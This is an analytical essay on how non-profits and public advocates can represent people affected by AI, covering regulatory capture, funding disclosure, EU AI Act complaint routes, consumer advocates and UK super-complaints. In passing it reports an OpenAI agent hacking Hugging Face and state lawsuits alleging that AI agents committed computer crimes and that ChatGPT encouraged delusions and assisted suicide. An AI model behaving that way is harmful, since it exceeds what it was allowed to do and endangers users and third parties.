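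The company may also capture the group. Evading the law is worth 1 more to it than complying, so it would pay up to 1 for the group's silence. If there is only one group and it accepts 0.5, the collusion resumes. If three groups can each sue and each wants 0.5, silencing them all would cost 1.5, so the company does better to comply. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore wanted the role to be contestable, so that a rival could replace a group that had grown too close to the company. This is a good argument against giving any one organisation, even an excellent one, a monopoly on representing people affected by AI.

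An overzealous group can make evading the law more profitable for a company than complying with it. Suppose the group sues whatever the company does, and each lawsuit costs the company 3. Complying then brings the company 0, while evading with the regulator's help brings it 1. Courts can prevent this by quickly dismissing baseless lawsuits. If they dismissed three in four lawsuits against compliant companies, at no cost to those companies, complying would bring 2.25, which is again more than evading.

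An outsider often can't tell cooperation from capture, because both can involve friendly meetings. One of noyb's 2021 complaints about tracking-or-subscription banners concerned the German magazine Der Spiegel. noyb reports that the Hamburg authority met the magazine's representatives several times and gave them feedback on proposed changes. It says the authority didn't hear the complainant, who learned of this only after the decision. After almost three years the authority held that the model was permissible in principle.

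noyb suspects the authority of encouraging unlawful practices. The facts fit that suspicion, but they also fit a regulator patiently persuading a company to improve. With a seat at the table, noyb could have found out which it was. The complainant has asked a court to overturn the decision.

### Consumer representatives in US insurance

Daniel Schwarcz's *Preventing Capture through Consumer Empowerment Programs* (2013) tests whether such programs can prevent capture in insurance regulation. Each US state regulates insurance separately, and the National Association of Insurance Commissioners drafts model rules that states can adopt. Insurers send lobbyists and technical experts to its meetings. Ordinary policyholders don't attend, so the association selects consumer representatives and helps pay for their travel.

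Schwarcz concluded that programmes like this can have a meaningful influence on regulation. The representatives mainly contributed expertise. Officials who would otherwise have heard only the industry's account of a technical rule also heard from somebody who had studied its effect on policyholders and could object in public if they ignored her. This is evidence for the part of the theory about information and access. It isn't evidence about the threat of lawsuits, since the representatives could speak at the association's meetings but had no power to prosecute an insurer.

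The study relies on case studies and cannot show what the rules would have looked like without the representatives. Schwarcz had been a representative himself, so he knew the programme closely and had some reason to view it favourably.

One weakness of the arrangement is that the regulators' own association helps the people who are supposed to hold regulators to account. A representative who causes too much trouble might not be chosen again, so having influence within the association can conflict with being independent of it. For AI, it would be safer if someone other than the regulator chose the representatives and if several organisations with different funding sources took part.

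### Pressure on AI groups

AI companies have recently taken a closer interest in who pays their critics. In 2025 OpenAI was defending a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder who opposed its plan to become a more conventional company. It sent subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents, to at least seven non-profits that had criticised it. One was Encode, a small group that campaigns for AI safety laws and had filed a brief supporting Musk in the case. Its lawyer, Nathan Calvin, said in October that a sheriff's deputy had brought a subpoena to his home and that OpenAI had demanded private messages about a Californian AI safety law that Encode supported.

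OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that subpoenas are a normal part of litigation and that Encode's intervention on Musk's side raised legitimate questions about who was funding it. Encode said that Musk was not funding it. Calvin saw the subpoena as an attempt to intimidate critics.

It was fair for OpenAI to ask who funds Encode, because a court should know if a competitor is secretly paying an organisation to attack a company. But OpenAI could have asked that without demanding Encode's correspondence about a bill. A small non-profit also has to pay a lawyer to answer such a demand, which costs a large company almost nothing to send. In Dutch practice, an organisation that sues shows its funding agreement to the judge and keeps its budget from its opponent, so the court can find out who funds it at much lower cost.

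Companies also fund advocacy they agree with. In January 2026 OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, dropped their rival California ballot proposals on chatbots and children and backed a joint one, which they presented as a strong set of protections. Other campaigners objected that a company should not help write the rules it will have to follow. The following month Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that supports AI safeguards, while investors and an OpenAI co-founder were financing a rival group opposed to strict state laws. Anthropic argued that the other side had far more money. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had already accused the company of using fear to capture regulators.

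None of this proves that the advocates changed their views for money, and Anthropic's donation went to a group whose aims were already public. The narrower danger for representation is that a group that relies on one AI company will find it hard to sue that company and may be quicker to notice faults in the company's competitors. For this reason, the Directive forbids funders to finance redress actions against their competitors, but the ban doesn't cover campaigning or complaints to regulators.

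Government funding has caused a similar dispute in the EU. Conservative members of the European Parliament accused the European Commission of paying environmental groups to lobby for its own policies. In April 2025 the Commission acknowledged that the work programmes attached to some groups' grant agreements had contained undue lobbying activities. That month the European Court of Auditors criticised the available information on EU grants to non-governmental organisations as fragmented.

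The groups replied that they had written the work programmes themselves, that the grants were legal and public, and that industry spends much more on lobbying. Both sides can be right, because the grants let groups take part in debates that companies would otherwise dominate but also gave politicians a way to punish groups they disliked. An AI group that depends on the Commission's money would have reason to hesitate before accusing the Commission of failing to enforce the AI Act.

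### Which safeguards work?

Disclosure takes little effort, and most other checks depend on it. The Hague judges could reject the Airbus foundation only because they had seen its contracts. But accounts with a single line marked "donations" don't show whether the money came from many small donors or one large one. Requiring organisations to name anyone who provides more than, say, 5% of their income would reveal dependence without exposing ordinary supporters. Such a rule would have applied to very few of noyb's members, who pay about €100 each.

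Letting members vote gives control to an organisation's supporters, but not to the people it represents. At noyb, the 5,400 supporting members have no such vote. Its governing assembly, which appoints the board, consists of 17 individuals, most of them experts in the field, and four institutions, including the City of Vienna. The assembly can judge whether the board is competent, which thousands of donors would find difficult, but benefit claimants and job applicants cannot vote against decisions that harm them. A larger electorate would be more democratic, but it might choose more popular cases, which would do little for people with obscure problems.

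The right to opt out does even less to keep a representative honest. It helps people with large claims, who can leave and sue alone, but someone who stands to receive £4.50 is unlikely to read the notice or the funding agreement.

Court review has the best record of these safeguards. The British tribunal cut a funder's demand from £179 million to about £68 million, and the Dutch judges stopped a case that its investors controlled. In both cases someone had a strong reason to challenge the arrangement, because Merricks wanted more for his group and Airbus wanted to avoid the lawsuit. Review is weakest when nobody in court objects, for example because an organisation, its funder and the defendant all want the same bad settlement. The Directive requires the court to examine every settlement but lets each state decide whether judges may reject one simply for being unfair, and states should give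 judges that power.

A court can only review cases that somebody brings, and it can't order a funder to pay for an injunction or an organisation to take on an unpopular group. The Directive requires states to ensure that costs don't prevent qualified entities from acting, for example through public funding, and lets them decide what happens to unclaimed compensation. States could use that compensation to fund cases that investors refuse. If 5% of Merricks's group claim, about £30 million of the Mastercard money will be left over for charity, roughly twenty times noyb's annual budget.

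## What AI law lets organisations do

The EU's AI Act, which has taken effect in stages since 2025, bans a few uses of AI and sets strict duties for "high-risk" ones, such as ranking job applicants or assessing benefit claims. It has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, the models behind most chatbots and agents. Any person or organisation can complain about a breach in any member state, without a mandate from the people affected. This is a much broader right than Article 80 of the GDPR guarantees organisations, but an authority that receives an AI Act complaint doesn't have to do much with it.

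### Seven routes

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act on 27 July 2026, a few days before most of the Act began to apply. It left the wording of the complaint rules unchanged but postponed many of the duties that an organisation might complain about. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes in the Act's full text.

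| Route | Who can use it | Applies from | What changed in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint (Article 85) | Any person or organisation | 2 August 2026 | The AI Office may now act on such complaints |
| Explanation of a decision (86) | The person affected | 2 August 2026 | The high-risk rules start 16 months later |
| Whistleblowing (87) | Insiders | 2 August 2026 | Nothing |
| Complaint about a model (89(2)) | Companies that build on the model | 2 August 2026 | Nothing |
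| Alert about a model (90) | A panel of scientists | 2 August 2026 | Nothing |
| Access to documents (77) | Equality bodies and similar public authorities | 2 August 2026 | Requests go through another regulator |
| Representative action (110) | Qualified entities | 27 July 2026 | It started six days earlier |

Each member state appoints one or more market surveillance authorities, the regulators that enforce the Act for most AI systems. The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models and some of the systems that companies build on them.

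Article 86 of the AI Act gives a right to individuals rather than organisations. A person adversely affected by a decision based on a listed high-risk system can ask whoever used the system to explain its role and the main elements of the decision. The Act has no equivalent of Article 80 of the GDPR, so national law decides whether an organisation may ask on that person's behalf. The right also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, and the GDPR requires explanations of many automated decisions. Until December 2027, when the rules defining high-risk systems take effect, an employer could argue that Article 86 doesn't yet cover any system.

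Article 87 extends the EU's whistleblower protection to reports about breaches of the Act. The AI Office opened an online tool for these reports in November 2025. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and board members among those who can use it, anonymously if they wish. An insider who takes documents straight to a campaigning organisation has less protection. The EU's whistleblower directive treats this as a public disclosure, which it protects only in some situations, for example if the authorities ignored an earlier report or the public is in imminent danger. Organisations should therefore usually advise insiders to report to the authorities first.

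Article 77 lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as national equality bodies, obtain documents. Since July 2026 they have had to ask the market surveillance authority, which must get the documents from the company if it doesn't have them. This adds a step, but the bodies keep any power they already had to ask the company directly. If the documents are insufficient, they can also ask the authority to organise a technical test of a high-risk system. A private organisation has neither power, but it can take its evidence to a body that has them.

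### No right to an answer

Article 85 requires market surveillance authorities to take complaints into account in their work and to handle them under their own procedures. It doesn't require them to investigate a particular complaint or to tell the complainant what happened.

| | GDPR | AI Act, Article 85 | Digital Services Act, Article 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can complain | The person affected, an organisation with her mandate and, in some states, one without | Any person or organisation | A user of the service, or an organisation with a user's mandate |
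| What the authority must do | Investigate as far as appropriate | Take the complaint into account | Assess it and pass it on where appropriate |
| What it must tell the complainant | Progress and outcome | Nothing specific | Its status, as national law provides |
| If three months pass in silence | The complainant can sue the authority | No special remedy | No special remedy |

The right to sue an authority that does not answer a complaint matters in practice, since the Swedish authority fined Spotify after noyb went to court. An organisation whose AI Act complaint went unanswered would have to find a remedy in national administrative law, which differs from state to state.

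The Act's preamble justifies this modest right by stating that EU and national law already provide effective remedies for people whom AI systems harm (European Commission, *Recital 170*). That is a fair point about someone who knows that a system harmed her and can afford a lawyer, but it doesn't help the people who most need a representative. The law firm Steptoe's guide, *EU AI Act Decoded*, describes the Act's rights as limited compared with the GDPR's.

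A better defence of Article 85 comes from product safety law, where a customer who reports a dangerous toaster is giving an inspector a tip, and the inspector decides which toasters to test. An inspector who doesn't have to hear every complainant can move faster. The GDPR gives complainants more rights, and its procedures have often taken years. But the product safety approach depends on inspectors who want to act. noyb's 101 identical complaints showed how much authorities differ in their willingness to act, even when they have a duty to respond.

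The AI Act gives the strongest rights to people who complain about the EU's own institutions. When the European Data Protection Supervisor considers fining an EU body under the Act, it must closely involve any complainants in the proceedings. The Act has no such rule for complaints about companies.

Some states were also late in setting up an authority. B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), a Danish newspaper report, noted on 6 August that Denmark had not yet named its regulator. Danes therefore had no national authority to receive the complaints they had a right to make.

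### The AI Office's complaints tool

Complaints about some AI systems go to the AI Office through an online form. The Office has exclusive power over a system if the same company or group also made the general-purpose model inside it, as with most well-known chatbots. The same applies to AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine, such as Instagram, TikTok or Google Search. National authorities remain responsible for several areas, including AI in products such as medical devices, AI in critical infrastructure, and systems that police forces and banks provide. They also supervise other businesses that use a system under the Office's control, so they would handle a complaint about a shop that uses such a chatbot badly, while the Office would handle one about the chatbot's maker.

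An organisation that complains to the European Commission's AI Office has to give its name and contact details, the country where the incident happened and a detailed description. It can write in any official EU language and attach documents. The Commission promises a reference number, confidential treatment and a message if the complaint falls outside the Office's remit, but it doesn't promise to report the result. The Office may refer the complaint to a national authority if the complainant agrees.

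The Office may use its powers in response to a good complaint even before it opens a formal investigation. It can demand information, inspect and seal offices in the EU, and order a company to keep its records. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover for most breaches and up to 7% for banned practices, or a fixed sum if that is higher. It can also impose daily penalties on a company that defies an order. It can end a case by accepting binding commitments from the company, without having to ask the complainant whether they are good enough.

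The company has a limited right to see the Office's file, but the complainant has no right to see it. Draft procedural rules from October 2026 would let operators see the file only through outside advisers, according to Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*. Under the draft, each of six investigative steps would also restart the Office's five-year period for imposing a fine, up to a limit of ten years. This would help organisations with complex complaints, since a slow investigation would be less likely to run out of time.

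An organisation that wants an answer may do better to go through a national authority. If the authority has good reasons to suspect a breach by a company the Office supervises, it can ask the Office to assess the matter. The Office must reply within four months, either saying that it will act or explaining why it won't. The reply goes to the authority, but an organisation that supplied the evidence can ask the authority what the Office said.

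Organisations could use this tool to help enforce a new ban. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has prohibited AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended for this purpose and those that foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images because they lack reasonable safeguards. Offlimits, which won a court order over Grok's images in March, could now send the same kind of evidence to the AI Office.

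By early December 2026, no organisation seems to have announced an Article 85 complaint, either to the Office or to a national authority.

### Who can complain about a model?

The AI Office's form excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which set out the duties of companies that make general-purpose models. All these companies must document their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Makers of the most advanced models must also test them, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

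Only a "downstream provider", meaning a business that builds an AI system on the model, can file a formal complaint about these duties. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) asks it to explain why it qualifies, set out the facts and email a signed form. Such a business has good reasons not to complain. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* points out that it would be accusing its own supplier, under its own name, in a file that the supplier may read and that the Commission keeps for ten years after closing the case.

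Excluding everyone but downstream providers from complaining about general-purpose AI models is probably lawful. Article 85 covers any infringement of the Act, but it sends complaints to market surveillance authorities, and only the Commission enforces the rules on models. If Article 85 applied to models, downstream providers wouldn't need a separate right to complain. An organisation could reply that under Recital 170 anyone can complain, without exceptions, but a recital can't create a right that the articles leave out.

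The best argument for this rule is the AI Office's small size. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that its evaluation unit had 36 staff in late July, and hundreds of millions of people use the models it supervises. Downstream providers also have a right to some technical documentation, so they may notice gaps in it.

Under Article 89(2) of the AI Act, only companies that build their own AI systems on a model can complain to the AI Office about its developer. These companies may well not know whether the developer skipped its tests for dangerous abilities, and people harmed by the model cannot complain unless they also build on it. A few days before the Office gained its enforcement powers, an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The victim of such an attack could complain only if it had built a system on the attacker's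 model. The Act already requires complaints under this rule to be properly reasoned. It could let representative organisations complain on the same condition, which would filter out most of the complaints that the Office fears.

Some organisations may already qualify as downstream providers. The Act counts anyone who offers an AI system under their own name as a provider, even if the system is free. A non-profit that runs an advice chatbot built on a developer's model therefore seems to be a downstream provider. The developer would object that the non-profit had built the chatbot only in order to complain, much as Belgium's data protection authority objected to noyb's complaints on behalf of its interns. That objection would be much weaker against a charity whose members had used its chatbot for a year than against one that had launched it the week before.

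An organisation without a chatbot can try to persuade the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts, to send the AI Office a "qualified alert". The panel may do this if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The panel doesn't have to consider what an organisation sends it, and the Office doesn't have to act on an alert. But the Office would find an alert from the panel harder to ignore than a letter from a campaign group.

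The Office can also act without a complaint. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests to model makers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began.

If the Commission neglects its duties, an organisation can complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The Ombudsman can criticise the Commission publicly but can't order it to act. In October 2026 she closed an inquiry about general-purpose models and their energy use. She encouraged the Commission to meet the AI Act's aims on energy data (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026).

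### Platforms and defective products

Article 53 of the Digital Services Act gives users of an online service, and organisations they have mandated, a right to complain to the national regulator where the user lives. Under Article 86, the organisation must be a non-profit, be lawfully set up in a member state and have statutory aims that include a legitimate interest in the Act. It needs no track record, so the test is easier to meet than the GDPR's. Platforms must also give priority to complaints that such organisations make through the platform's own system. But the Act gives organisations no right to complain formally on their own initiative.

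Organisations already use the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). BEUC and its partners complained to the European Commission and national authorities that Meta, TikTok and Google were failing to stop financial scam adverts. Digital Watch's *Consumer groups file DSA complaints against Meta, TikTok and Google* reports that they found nearly 900 suspicious adverts in 13 countries between December 2025 and March 2026. Organisations can also go to court. In October 2025, in a case brought by Bits of Freedom, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users choose a timeline that isn't based on profiling and to respect that choice.

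The new Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation for harm caused by defective products, expressly including software and AI. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Victims must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused their damage, but not that the company was careless. National law may let an organisation claim on victims' behalf, and qualified entities can also enforce the Directive for consumers.

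The Directive also makes it easier to challenge an AI system whose workings are secret. Once a victim has made a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose evidence. The court must presume a defect if the company refuses, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. A regulator's finding under the AI Act could therefore save many victims the work of proving a defect, which gives an organisation good reason to complain to the regulator even if it expects no reply.

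The Directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover discrimination, breaches of privacy or purely financial loss, so the customers who paid €20 too much can't use it to claim compensation. The Commission proposed a separate law to help victims of AI sue over other kinds of damage but withdrew it in 2025.

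### California and New York

The two main American laws on severe AI risks leave enforcement to state officials. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most powerful models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. Only the state's attorney general can sue for a breach, for up to $1 million per violation. Members of the public can report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services but have no right to a response. Staff who work on these risks can sue if their employer retaliates.

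New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027, including reporting incidents within 72 hours. There too, the attorney general can seek penalties, but private organisations can't sue.

Under SB 53, organisations can still compare a company's conduct with the plan it had to publish. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI disputed this reading. The group did not need an insider to make its case, but it could do little more than publish the accusation and hope that the attorney general would take it up.

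### Three cases

Three hypothetical cases illustrate what each route offers. In the first, an employer's software marks down applicants with foreign-sounding names. In the second, a phone shop's chatbot misinforms customers about their rights. In the third, a developer releases a powerful model without testing it for severe risks.

| Route | Biased hiring system | Misleading chatbot | Neglected severe risks |
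|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act complaint (85) | National authority, mostly from December 2027 | National authority or AI Office, if the chatbot hides that it is AI | Excluded |
| Explanation (86) | The applicant asks the employer | No | No |
| Whistleblowing (87) | Staff of the employer or the software company | Staff of the shop or the chatbot's maker | The developer's staff |
| Complaint about a model (89(2)) | The software company, if it builds on someone else's model | The chatbot's maker, likewise | Companies that build on the model |
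| Scientific panel (90) | No | No | Yes, if the risk is concrete |
| Documents (77) | Equality body | Rarely | Rarely |
| Representative action (110) | No, applicants aren't consumers | Yes | Untested |
| Digital Services Act (53) | Only if a platform is involved | Only if a platform is involved | Only if a platform is involved |
| Product Liability Directive | No | Only for injury or similar damage | After an accident |
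| SB 53 and RAISE | No | No | Attorney general |

### The biased hiring system

An organisation that has sent 1,000 pairs of applications and found a clear preference for local names can complain to the national authority now. But the complaint must be about a breach of the Act, and the duty to check a hiring system's data for bias does not start until 2 December 2027. The Act's bans already apply, so if the software also guesses applicants' emotions from their faces or voices in video interviews, the organisation can complain about that immediately.

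Even after December 2027 the complaint could fail, because the Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market by then unless their design changes significantly. A software company that sells its first copy in March 2027 can go on selling the same design to private employers without meeting the new requirements. Public employers have until August 2030 to comply. Companies update AI software often, so the exemption may matter less than it seems, but an organisation would have to show that an update was significant, and the company holds the evidence.

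For a newer system, the organisation's evidence could lead the authority to demand the training data and, under certain conditions, the source code, and then to order the software company to correct or withdraw the system. The organisation might never learn of these steps. A rejected applicant has a right to an explanation, which the organisation can help her request. If 200 applicants share their explanations, the organisation may be able to spot a pattern.

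Until then, the organisation's most useful partner is the equality body, which can investigate discrimination under existing law and use Article 77 to request any documents the authority holds. The organisation's paired test gives the equality body a reason to request them.

### The misleading chatbot

EU law gives people who buy online 14 days to return most goods. Suppose the phone shop's chatbot tells customers that they can't return an opened phone. An organisation asks the chatbot about this in 500 separate conversations and gets the wrong answer in 120 of them. With that many tests, the true error rate for the organisation's questions is very likely between 20% and 28%.

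The AI Act is of little use here. It requires that people be told a chatbot is a machine, and it bans manipulation that causes significant harm, but it has no general rule that a chatbot's answers must be true. A complaint about the false answers alone would probably fail.

Ordinary consumer law fits much better, because a shop may not mislead customers about their rights, whether through a salesperson or a machine. A qualified entity can use the 120 saved answers to ask a court for an injunction, and the court must give a reasoned decision. Customers who kept a phone they wanted to return could also claim redress.

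If the chatbot pretended to be human, the organisation could complain to the national authority, or to the AI Office if the chatbot's maker also made the model. A screenshot would be enough to start with. The organisation could also sue for breach of the AI Act itself, because Article 110 has added the Act to the laws that qualified entities can enforce.

Dangerous advice is harder to classify. If a chatbot recommends a harmful dose of medicine, the Product Liability Directive may apply, but it covers software and not mere information. A court would have to decide whether the software or the information caused the injury.

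### The developer that neglects severe risks

Suppose a developer's employee tells the Dutch non-profit with its own engineers and 4,000 members that the developer skipped testing whether a new model could attack hospital systems. That would breach Article 55, which the AI Office has been able to enforce since August 2026. The non-profit would have better evidence than in most cases, but it couldn't use the complaints tool.

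The employee has the best access to the Office. She can use the whistleblower tool to send documents anonymously, follow the progress of her report and answer questions through a secure inbox. The non-profit can help her describe the problem in terms of Article 55, and its engineers can explain why the missing tests matter. The non-profit can also write to the scientific panel, or ask companies that build on the model to complain. The Office makes the decision in every case, and only the employee has an assured way to follow what happens.

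A lawsuit is the only route that doesn't depend on the AI Office. Article 110 brings the whole AI Act, including Articles 53 to 55, under the Representative Actions Directive. A qualified entity could therefore ask a court to order the missing tests, even though it couldn't complain about them to the Office.

The developer would object that the Commission has exclusive power to enforce the rules on models, and that these rules protect the public in general and not consumers. The first objection is weaker, because the Act divides powers between public authorities and doesn't forbid private lawsuits. In competition law, national courts regularly hear private claims about conduct that the Commission also polices. The second objection is more serious for hospital patients, who may not count as consumers, than for people who pay the developer for its chatbot. No court has yet decided either point.

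The non-profit would also have to show that the developer's tests are missing without exposing the employee. Public material, such as a safety report that omits a test the developer had promised, could help. If that is enough to support the claim, the court can order the developer to hand over its test records. A developer that had done the tests could end the case quickly by producing the records.

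## Other ways to represent diffuse interests

Electricity customers have long had the same problem as many people affected by AI. A price rise costs each household a few dollars a month, and the evidence on whether the rise is necessary is in the company's accounts. Most American states responded by paying a public official to argue for customers. California pays private groups that make useful arguments on customers' behalf, and British law lets selected organisations require a regulator to respond to them. American attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, can sue companies, and ten of them sued OpenAI between June and November 2026.

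### A public official for electricity customers

An American electricity company usually needs a state commission's permission to raise its prices. In a rate review, the commission decides how much profit the company may earn on its shareholders' money, which costs it may pass on, and how households and businesses share the bill. Since 1970, 33 states have created consumer advocates, publicly funded offices that take part in these reviews and can appeal against the result. Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller (2013), in *The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy*, estimate that the average office had 10 to 15 staff and a budget of $1 million to $2 million in 2009.

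An advocate receives everything the company submits to the commission, can hire its own experts, and has the right to take part. Holburn and Vanden Bergh (2006), in *Consumer capture of regulatory institutions*, explain that commissions could previously refuse to admit consumer representatives, so a group might spend part of its money arguing to be admitted.

In 2006 Commonwealth Edison asked Illinois to allow it a return of 11%. The Citizens Utility Board hired an expert who used a different valuation method and argued for a much lower return. The commission allowed 10.045%, slightly below the 10.19% that its own staff had recommended. The board's involvement may explain the lower figure, but one case isn't enough to establish that.

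Holburn and Spiller (2002), in *Interest Group Representation in Administrative Institutions*, studied rate reviews from the 1980s and found that commissions allowed returns 0.19 to 0.37 percentage points lower where there was an advocate. Fremeth and colleagues studied all 1,349 major reviews from 1980 to 2007, controlling for lasting differences between states.

| Outcome | Average | Estimated effect of an advocate |
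|---|---|---|
| Chance of a rate review in a given year | 28% | 14 percentage points lower |
| Allowed return | 13.5% | 0.45 percentage points lower |
| Household's yearly bill, through the lower return | | About $6 lower |
| Household's yearly bill, through businesses paying a larger share | | About $42 lower |

Rate reviews are rarer because companies put off asking for increases when they expect opposition. The lower return costs the average company $7.9 million a year, several times an advocate's whole budget. That money moves from shareholders to customers, so it isn't a net saving to society.

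The $42 is much less certain than the $6. It depends on only three states that created an advocate between 1990 and 2007, and businesses pay for it, including small shops that may be no better organised than households.

As a check, Fremeth and colleagues predicted which states would have an advocate from whether they had an ombudsman, an official who investigates complaints about government and takes no part in rate reviews. This raised the estimated effect on returns to 0.83 points. The check works only if states with an ombudsman don't favour consumers in other ways, but they may well do so, for example by appointing sympathetic commissioners. Fremeth and colleagues also report a larger effect on household bills, but their printed coefficients imply almost none. An advocate lowers the ratio of household to business prices by 0.451, less 0.007 for each percentage point of sales that goes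 to businesses. At the average business share of 64%, the reduction is almost zero.

I'd trust the finding on returns, which two studies support, more than the finding on who pays.

An advocate for people affected by AI could read a company's file at the regulator, which would help people who can't see what a system does to them. But electricity advocates benefit from two rules that AI law mostly lacks. A company that wants more money has to go to the commission, so advocates have a hearing to attend. The commission also has to base its decision on the evidence, so it can't just ignore the advocate. Fremeth and colleagues warn that British advocates may achieve less because regulators there have a weaker duty to answer them. The AI Act's duty to "take into account" a complaint is also weak. An AI advocate would therefore need a fixed point to intervene, such as before the AI Office accepts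 a company's commitments.

Politicians usually choose the advocate, which puts the advocate's independence in doubt. Governors appoint the head of the office in 15 states and attorneys general in seven. Yet the offices are durable, and Fremeth and colleagues knew of no state that had abolished one. Holburn and Vanden Bergh found that Democratic governments were more likely to create an advocate when they were unsure of re-election, apparently to protect their policies from the next government.

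### Super-complaints

Under the UK's Enterprise Act 2002, a consumer organisation designated by the government can complain to the competition authority that a feature of a market significantly harms consumers. The authority must publish a response within 90 days saying whether it will act and why. Designated organisations include Citizens Advice, a charity, and Which?, a consumer association funded mainly by subscriptions. They pay for their own complaints, but the authority pays for any investigation.

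| Super-complaint | Authority's answer | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance on loan repayments (Citizens Advice, 2005) | It began a market study | A ban on selling the insurance together with the loan |
| Pubs that must buy beer from their landlord (Campaign for Real Ale, 2009) | No action | The group went to a tribunal, and the authority gave the same answer in 2010 |
| Fees for paying by card (Which?, 2011) | It recommended changing the law | A ban on excessive fees from 2013 |
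| Supermarket offers (Which?, 2015) | It found some misleading offers but no widespread problem | Mostly guidance |
| Higher prices for loyal customers (Citizens Advice, 2018) | It agreed that the problem was serious | A ban in home and motor insurance from 2022 |

The loan insurance case had the largest consequences. Lenders paid back about £38 billion between 2011 and 2019, but Citizens Advice was not solely responsible. Most of the money was paid after the financial regulator made separate rules, the banks lost a court challenge and consumers made millions of individual complaints. The 90-day deadline led to a quick answer, but the remedies took years.

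A super-complaint doesn't have to allege that anybody broke the law. This makes it one of the few tools suited to harm that many lawful systems cause together, where an organisation has no breach to take to court. For example, insurers that charged loyal customers more were mostly acting lawfully, and those customers couldn't see what a new customer would pay. An organisation could make a similar complaint about a pricing algorithm.

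The Online Safety Act 2023 created a similar procedure for online services, which has operated since the end of 2025. An eligible organisation can complain to Ofcom, the communications regulator, that features of services or the conduct of their providers cause significant harm, create a material risk of it, or seriously affect free speech. Ofcom has to accept a complaint about a single company only if the matter is particularly important or affects a particularly large number of people. Ofcom decides whether the organisation qualifies and then normally has about 90 days to answer.

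The Online Safety Act's super-complaint procedure is less than a year old, so it has no record like that of the Enterprise Act. Its wording is promising for AI because a risk of harm is enough for a complaint. But the Online Safety Act mainly covers search engines and services where users see each other's content, so an organisation can't use the procedure against software that ranks job applicants.

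An equivalent right in the AI Act would fix the weakest part of Article 85 with little extra work. Qualified entities could demand a reasoned answer from the AI Office, including about models, where the scientific panel's alerts do not oblige it to act. With a few dozen evaluators, the office could reasonably object to another deadline, but British organisations have made fewer than one super-complaint a year on average, and the law could limit each organisation to one or two.

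### Paying groups that help the regulator

California pays private groups to take part in its utility proceedings. A group that represents customers can claim its lawyers' and experts' fees, at market rates, if it meets two conditions. It must have made a substantial contribution, meaning the state's utilities commission adopted at least part of its facts, legal arguments or recommendations. It must also show that taking part without payment would be a significant financial hardship. A group can show this if each member's stake is small compared with the cost of effective participation, as is typically the case with diffuse interests.

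The utility pays the award and recovers it through customers' bills. An award of $200,000 spread over five million customers costs each four cents. Compulsory payment prevents free-riding and was one of Olson's solutions for large groups.

The payments don't depend on damages, so they can support work that a commercial funder would refuse, such as a request for better safeguards. But a group that spends $100,000 on each of ten proceedings and contributes substantially to only seven recovers $700,000 and has to find the other $300,000 elsewhere. It also gets the money only after the decision, so a new group without savings will struggle to start.

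A fair objection is that the commission decides whether its own critics deserve payment. A group that depends on awards has a reason to make arguments the commission is likely to adopt, and to avoid saying that the commission's whole approach is wrong. Customers may also pay twice for the same work, since California has a public advocate too. To prevent this, the law discourages contributions that merely duplicate another party's.

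Payment doesn't guarantee that households benefit. Ontario, Canada, also pays groups that take part in energy hearings, through a levy on utilities. *Consumer Advocacy in Ontario's Energy Sector*, an article in a journal on energy regulation, puts these awards at more than C$5 million in the year to March 2015. A 2016 policy brief of the same name from Ivey Business School complained that large industrial and commercial consumer organisations dominated representation there. A condition like California's hardship test helps, because a steel company with a large stake would struggle to meet it.

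For AI, a levy on large developers could fund payments to organisations whose evidence contributes to an enforcement decision. Because payment would not depend on the number of complaints, organisations would have no financial reason to submit duplicates. But the regulator would have to publish enough of its reasoning to show which evidence it used.

### Eight states against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that the suits share counsel and contain long identical passages. The states mainly allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially to parents, when it was harmful. They say it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to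 discourage suicide and violence. They also object to the collection of children's data and to AI agents that committed computer crimes.

Florida sued OpenAI in June, and California's attorney general followed in November, accusing the company of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public (Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026)).

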